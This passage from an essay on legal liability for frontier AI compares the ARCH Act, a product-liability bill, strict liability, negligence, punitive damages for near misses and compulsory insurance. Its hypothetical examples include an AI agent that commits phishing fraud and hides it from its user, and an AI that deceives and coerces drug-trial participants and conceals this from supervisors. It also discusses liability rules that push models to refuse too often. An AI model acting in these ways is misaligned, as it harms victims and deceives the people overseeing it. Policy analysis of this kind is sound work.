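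A threshold fixed in advance helps companies and insurers, who need to know who would be liable before anything goes wrong. It also spares small developers a risk that might deter investors. This exemption does limited harm to victims, because a company worth $20 million can't pay for a $1 billion catastrophe under any rule.

The institute's summary describes the covered models as trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the bill applies that threshold to the company. The bill's definition of a frontier model does not mention compute. Once a company had used more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, it would also be strictly liable for catastrophes caused by its smaller general-purpose models. The bill's version is better, because under the summary's version a company could avoid strict liability by training a huge model, distilling its abilities into a small one and releasing only the small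 one.

If one frontier developer derives a model from another's, including by distillation, the bill also makes the two share liability for it. This covers the distilled models that Europe's guidelines and New York's amended law leave out. But it might also make a company liable for a model that a rival distilled from its own without permission.

### Unexpected behaviour and published weights

Under the ARCH Act, it would be no defence that a model "acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design". This seems to rule out arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, which California's AB 316 still allows.

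Suppose the purchasing agent's powder and oil ignite in a port warehouse, and the fire does $2 billion of damage. If the agent runs on a frontier developer's model, that developer would probably owe the full amount, although nobody was at fault. A small company that had turned the model into a purchasing agent would owe nothing under the Act. The developer's best argument would be that a purchase any careful buyer might have made was not the legal cause of an unknown chemical reaction, since American courts often consider foreseeability when deciding whether a consequence is too remote.

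The bill is more lenient towards open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's parameters is strictly liable only for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophes, and only for five years after release. The drafters presumably thought it unfair to hold a company liable for everything strangers might do with copies it can't update or withdraw. However, this means a developer has narrower liability when it releases a model in a way that gives it less control. The difference may be small in practice, because a developer can easily foresee that someone will strip the safeguards from a published model and use it for a cyberattack.

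The drafters limited this clause to foreseeable harm, which implied that the main clause has no such limit. They went further than Gabriel Weil, the law professor who compared frontier AI to a pet tiger. Weil describes the existing rule as requiring those who conduct an abnormally dangerous activity to pay for "all foreseeable harms that arise from" its inherent danger. A tiger's owner pays when it bites someone, but probably not when a visitor catches an unknown disease from its fur. On Weil's account, strict liability would not cover the port fire.

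### The companion bill on defective products

The Future of Life Institute published a second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, which covers harm of any size. It would classify frontier models as products even when companies provide them as a service, a point that OpenAI and the families suing it now dispute.

The proposal's threshold is much lower. A company is a frontier developer if it has passed 10^26 FLOP *or* has a frontier model. A general-purpose model is frontier if it could cause a single death or severe psychological harm when operating without meaningful human control. A start-up's companion chatbot for teenagers could meet that test, so the definition excludes few general-purpose models.

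| | ARCH Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove | The model caused the harm | A defect in the model caused the harm |
| Training compute | The developer must have passed 10^26 FLOP | Passing 10^26 FLOP is enough but not necessary |
| Size of the harm | Catastrophic | Any size |
| Who may have to pay | Frontier developers | Developers, distributors and deployers who contributed to the harm |
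| Published models that others modify | The developer pays for foreseeable catastrophes for five years | The developer stays liable if it should have expected the modification |
| Missing records | No rule | The court may assume that they would have counted against the developer |

To decide whether a model was defective, courts would look at how the developer had tested it and whether a person could have stopped it in time. A purchasing agent that ordered varnish remover without asking for approval would do badly on this test. Courts would also consider other companies' practices, but matching them would not be a complete defence. If the model involved qualified as frontier, the neighbour could use this bill to claim for her house, and a family like the Raines could use it to claim for a death. Neither could claim under the ARCH Act for a single house or a single death.

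### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil first points to the difficulty victims would have in proving fault. The company holds the evidence they need, and even the company may be unable to explain why its model did what it did.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. The user is innocent, and the victims may be unable to name anything the developer should have done differently. Weil helped draft a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for such cases. The bill makes the developer liable if the agent's conduct would be a legal wrong had a human done it, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could have foreseen it.

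Better evidence would not help a victim whose injury came from a risk that careful developers also take. Companies do not yet know how to make very capable models reliably safe, so a company that follows the best existing practice may still release a dangerous model. Renee Henson argues similarly in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024) that strict liability suits AI because its creators admit they don't know what it can do, for good or ill.

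Weil also thinks courts ask too narrow a question about negligence. When a driver in a heavy SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether he could have driven a lighter car. Weil expects courts to ask similarly whether an AI company ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have waited another year. Under strict liability, the company has to consider this itself, because it will pay for the accidents the usual tests fail to prevent.

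When a company harms others without paying for it, economists call the harm an external cost and often recommend a tax. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, explains why liability may suit AI better. Governments can measure each tonne of carbon dioxide but can't trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Nobody knows how much danger an AI training run creates, but victims can more often trace an accident to a particular system. Liability also works when experts disagree about the danger, because a developer that thinks its model is safe can release it and will pay little if it is right.

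Some harms are too indirect for lawsuits to address. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next model injures someone. Weil accepts that nobody could plausibly hold Meta liable for that injury, and therefore thinks open-weight models may need some direct regulation.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan disputes Weil's claim that negligence law can't cover the decision to release a model, and also has a broader objection to strict liability. A company that bears all the costs of its product but collects only part of the benefits will supply too little of it, and general-purpose models bring many benefits that their developers aren't paid for.

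He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm himself, it will make the model refuse too often. Under negligence, it pays only if giving the answer was unjustified. The same problem arises with misuse. If a model teaches a beginner to program and he later uses that skill to steal from someone's cryptocurrency wallet, it would be odd to make the developer pay for having taught him.

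Weil would reward such benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes, and have developers pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't change what a company gains by refusing a particular question. A government would have to reward each kind of useful answer, and he doubts that any could. His argument is the stronger one for everyday information, but it is harder to think of public benefits that would be lost if developers became reluctant to let models help strangers design a pathogen.

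The ARCH Act could still have this problem even though it applies only to catastrophes, because it adds up deaths over a year, and a popular model could reach 100 through ordinary advice. Suppose 50 million people ask a model about their symptoms each year, and one in 400,000 dies because the answer was reasonable but wrong. The developer would be strictly liable for all 125 deaths, even if better answers had saved 2,000 other people, and might stop the model from answering medical questions. A state could prevent this by limiting the strict rule to single events or to a list of dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, but it would then lose the clause that could help families after a series of suicides.

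Ramakrishnan also doubts that frontier AI fits the category of abnormally dangerous activities. Courts have generally refused to apply this category to gun sellers, because the danger comes from how buyers use the guns. The most recent restatement of American tort law, an influential summary for judges, excludes activities in common use, and dangerous AI abilities are spreading. A legislature can override these rules, as the ARCH Act would. But in Ramakrishnan's view it would still be hard to say which abilities are abnormally dangerous. Running a whole cyberattack on a power grid might be one, but it is less clear whether finding flaws in complicated code, or in simple code, would be. He thinks judges would end up weighing risks against benefits, which they do more openly under negligence. The ARCH Act avoids this difficulty by setting thresholds for compute and the size of the harm, but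 this produces arbitrary results near each threshold.

He accepts that proving fault can be too hard for victims and proposes to make it easier within negligence law. Under his "behavioural malfunction" doctrine, a victim who showed that a model had plainly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A malfunction might be an act that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or a clear breach of what society expects of a safe model. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had been careful.

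In Weil's phishing case, the victims could show that the agent had committed fraud, and the jury could infer that the developer had been careless. The two scholars would disagree only if the developer persuaded the jury that it had taken reasonable care, in which case Weil would still hold it liable and Ramakrishnan would not.

Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. This could help Hugging Face, whose losses from the July intrusion are hard to classify as property damage. It would not help the neighbour after the powder and oil ignited, because the agent did nothing resembling a wrong.

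### A $1 trillion harm and a $100 billion company

Both kinds of liability work badly when a company can't pay for the harm. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, and its new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

But the company can't lose more than it has, so under strict liability its own expected loss is

1/1,000 × $100 billion = $100 million

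The company therefore bears only a tenth of the danger it creates. The table shows how much it would save by taking each of three precautions, all of which are worth taking under Hand's formula. The negligence figures assume that the company is certain to lose in court if it skips the precaution and certain to win if it takes it.

| Precaution | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
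|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of the catastrophe | $80 million | $500 million | $50 million | $100 million |
| Cut the harm from $1 trillion to $200 billion | $80 million | $800 million | Nothing | $100 million |
| Halve the chance by a more expensive method | $300 million | $500 million | $50 million | $100 million |

Under strict liability, the company would take none of the precautions. The second would gain it nothing, since harm of $200 billion would bankrupt it as surely as harm of $1 trillion. Ramakrishnan makes this point with a developer choosing between a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under negligence, the company would take either of the $80 million precautions, because a careful company owes nothing. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence a company's lawyers can tell its executives that careful testing might save the company, which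 they can't do under strict liability.

This advantage depends on victims being able to prove carelessness. If they could do so only 40% of the time, the company's expected loss from skipping a precaution would be $40 million, and it would not spend $80 million to avoid that. If halving the chance cost $45 million, the company would pay for it under strict liability but not under negligence. Weil's complaint about proof is therefore also an answer to Ramakrishnan's argument about insolvency, and the malfunction doctrine matters partly because it would let victims succeed more than 40% of the time.

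Neither rule would make the company spend $300 million to prevent $500 million of expected harm. The ARCH Act doesn't address this, since it doesn't require insurance and plaintiffs can't collect more than the developer has.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to pay for. He proposes making developers pay earlier, when a smaller accident shows that a much worse one could have happened.

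His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk was $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

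The sum is high enough only if a developer can expect about one such accident per deployment. If only one deployment in ten led to a near miss that reached court, a developer would pay an average of $200 million per deployment for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be ten times as large to cover the full risk.

The $100 billion company already bears $100 million of its $1 billion risk, so punitive damages would have to cover the other $900 million. Weil considers two cases, 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe and only ten. With 1,000, the company could expect one near miss from its model and would owe $900 million for it, which it could afford. With ten, the chance of a near miss would be 1 in 100, and the company would have to pay $90 billion for one, almost everything it has. If near misses were any rarer, punitive damages could no longer cover the risk.

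Courts would also have to change their practice. They usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they hesitate to award a large multiple of the victim's loss. In the drug trial, the multiple is 200. Weil replies that state courts can change these rules, and so could legislatures.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, the independent researcher Cristian Trout (2024) doubts that the method would work even then, because suitable near misses may be hard to find and juries' estimates of a catastrophe's probability would vary wildly. A company facing such unpredictable awards might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research. Weil answers that any policy for reducing the risk, including a regulator's rules, needs an estimate of its size. A jury at least makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed. This is a fair reply to the objection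 that juries would be guessing, but companies would still find the awards hard to predict.

*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* also warns that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. It proposes awarding the largest damages when preventing the small accident would also have made the large one less likely. A chatbot's bad advice about a tax return would not qualify, but the intrusion at Hugging Face plausibly would, since monitoring that stopped those agents might also stop an agent with a more dangerous aim.

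### Compulsory insurance and nuclear power

Trout prefers that developers pay before anything goes wrong, as nuclear power companies do. The United States passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private companies were reluctant to build reactors that might cause more damage than they could pay for. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that the Act limits the industry's liability for a nuclear accident to the maximum insurance available. Operators must buy insurance up to that limit, and the public in effect bears any harm beyond it.

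In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes adapting this scheme for developers of frontier models. Their liability would be strict, limited to a fixed sum, and exclusive, so victims could sue the developer but not its customers or suppliers. It would apply to events that caused a catastrophe and to near misses that easily could have. Developers would have to carry insurance for it.

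Trout argues that a limit on liability need not favor the industry. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, and the law can do better by setting the limit well above the company's assets and requiring it to insure the full amount. A $200 billion limit would double what victims could recover from a company worth $100 billion. Trout doubts that a much higher limit would make companies more careful, and expects that it would mainly discourage them from building models.

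Trout gives another reason to make insurance compulsory. The company that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, and insurance would make it pay a premium based on someone else's estimate.

For harm beyond the limit, the government would charge developers a fee for each training run, based on the risk. If prices were accurate, the $100 billion company would pay

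- a premium of at least 1/1,000 × $200 billion = $200 million for the insured part
- a fee of 1/1,000 × $800 billion = $800 million for the rest

The total is $1 billion, the full expected harm. Halving the chance of the catastrophe would save the company $500 million, so it would now take even the $300 million precaution. Because the fee is due before any harm occurs, the company would also pay for the possibility of harm so great that no government could compensate the survivors.

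The right fee is hard to set. American nuclear operators used to pay the government a fee that depended only on a plant's maximum power, so an operator could not lower it by running the plant more safely. Trout proposes regularly surveying experts, including developers, to estimate the risks. Each would also predict the others' answers, and experts would earn more for giving answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted. In theory, each expert does best by answering honestly as long as most of the others do. To remove the temptation to lie, the government could ignore a developer's own estimates when calculating that developer's fee. The survey would still be limited to what the experts know.

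He would also set the threshold for this scheme by "effective compute", which multiplies FLOP by an estimate of how efficient the training methods are. If better methods get three times as much from each operation, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP counts as 1.2 × 10^26. The ARCH Act could use the same adjustment to keep its threshold current, though a public body would have to estimate the multiplier.

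Private insurers could not yet cover sums of this size. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Paris Convention, an international agreement on nuclear liability, under which at least €700 million comes from private insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from a group of states. Together these amount to €1.5 billion, less than 1% of the $200 billion limit. According to the same paper, disputes are also likely over what counts as an insurable AI incident.

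Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects examples of insurers that won customers by charging too little, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. He still thinks insurers could reduce the danger if the law made them concentrate on catastrophes. He would prefer the leading developers to jointly own a single specialised insurer, which would inspect them all. The law would forbid a developer to set up an insurer that covered only itself. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the paper but might profit from such a rule.

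The nuclear industry offers some support for joint inspection. One jointly owned insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded to regulate itself. When a power company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

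Weil has proposed insurance requirements under which a developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or the developer raised enough money to cover the risk itself. However, he rejects a limit on liability like the one for nuclear power. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so regulators can require it and liability mainly has to compensate victims. Nobody can yet write rules that would make a very capable AI model safe, so Weil wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

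This is a good objection to copying the Price-Anderson Act by itself, since a developer whose liability were capped at $200 billion, with no further charge, would have no reason to worry about the next $800 billion in damage. The objection is weaker against Trout's whole scheme, in which the government's fee covers the damage above the cap.

### Who would look for the dangers

Ramakrishnan's last objection applies to liability of any kind. A company that tests its model for dangers creates evidence that victims can use against it. The results may show that the model can cause the harm the victims suffered and that the company knew this, which could lead to punitive damages. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company not to run the test, or at least not to publish the results.

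He thinks that strict liability makes this worse, because causation becomes the main thing a victim has to prove. A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps logs that may link the model to a cyberattack. If it publishes the parameters instead, the victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Under negligence, the company has to weigh the advantage of being harder to trace against the risk that a jury will think publication careless, a risk that strict liability removes. The companion bill partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to keep records for six years, but the ARCH Act has no such rule.

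Weil, on the other hand, argues that only strict liability gives companies a reason to look for new precautions. Under negligence, a company can usually avoid liability by doing what careful companies already do. Under strict liability, it saves money whenever it discovers a danger in time to remove it cheaply. That gives it a good reason to investigate privately, but no reason to tell its rivals or the public what it finds.

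Ramakrishnan concludes that liability by itself is "in certain respects perverse" as a way of governing frontier AI. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to make sure, before an accident, that developers investigate and reduce the risks. Weil replies that regulators know less than developers and would have to judge the risk earlier than a jury would. He adds that regulators can spread existing good practices but are poorly placed to discover new ones. He would still consider an official approval system like the one for medicines if near misses proved too rare for punitive damages to work.

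Weil's objection applies mainly to detailed rules about how to build a model. A regulator doesn't need to know more than the developer to make the developer run tests, keep the results and show them to an independent expert. The ARCH Act requires none of this. If a state adopted the Act without such rules, the $100 billion company would still bear only a tenth of the expected harm, and nobody outside the company would have to examine the risk before the model was released.
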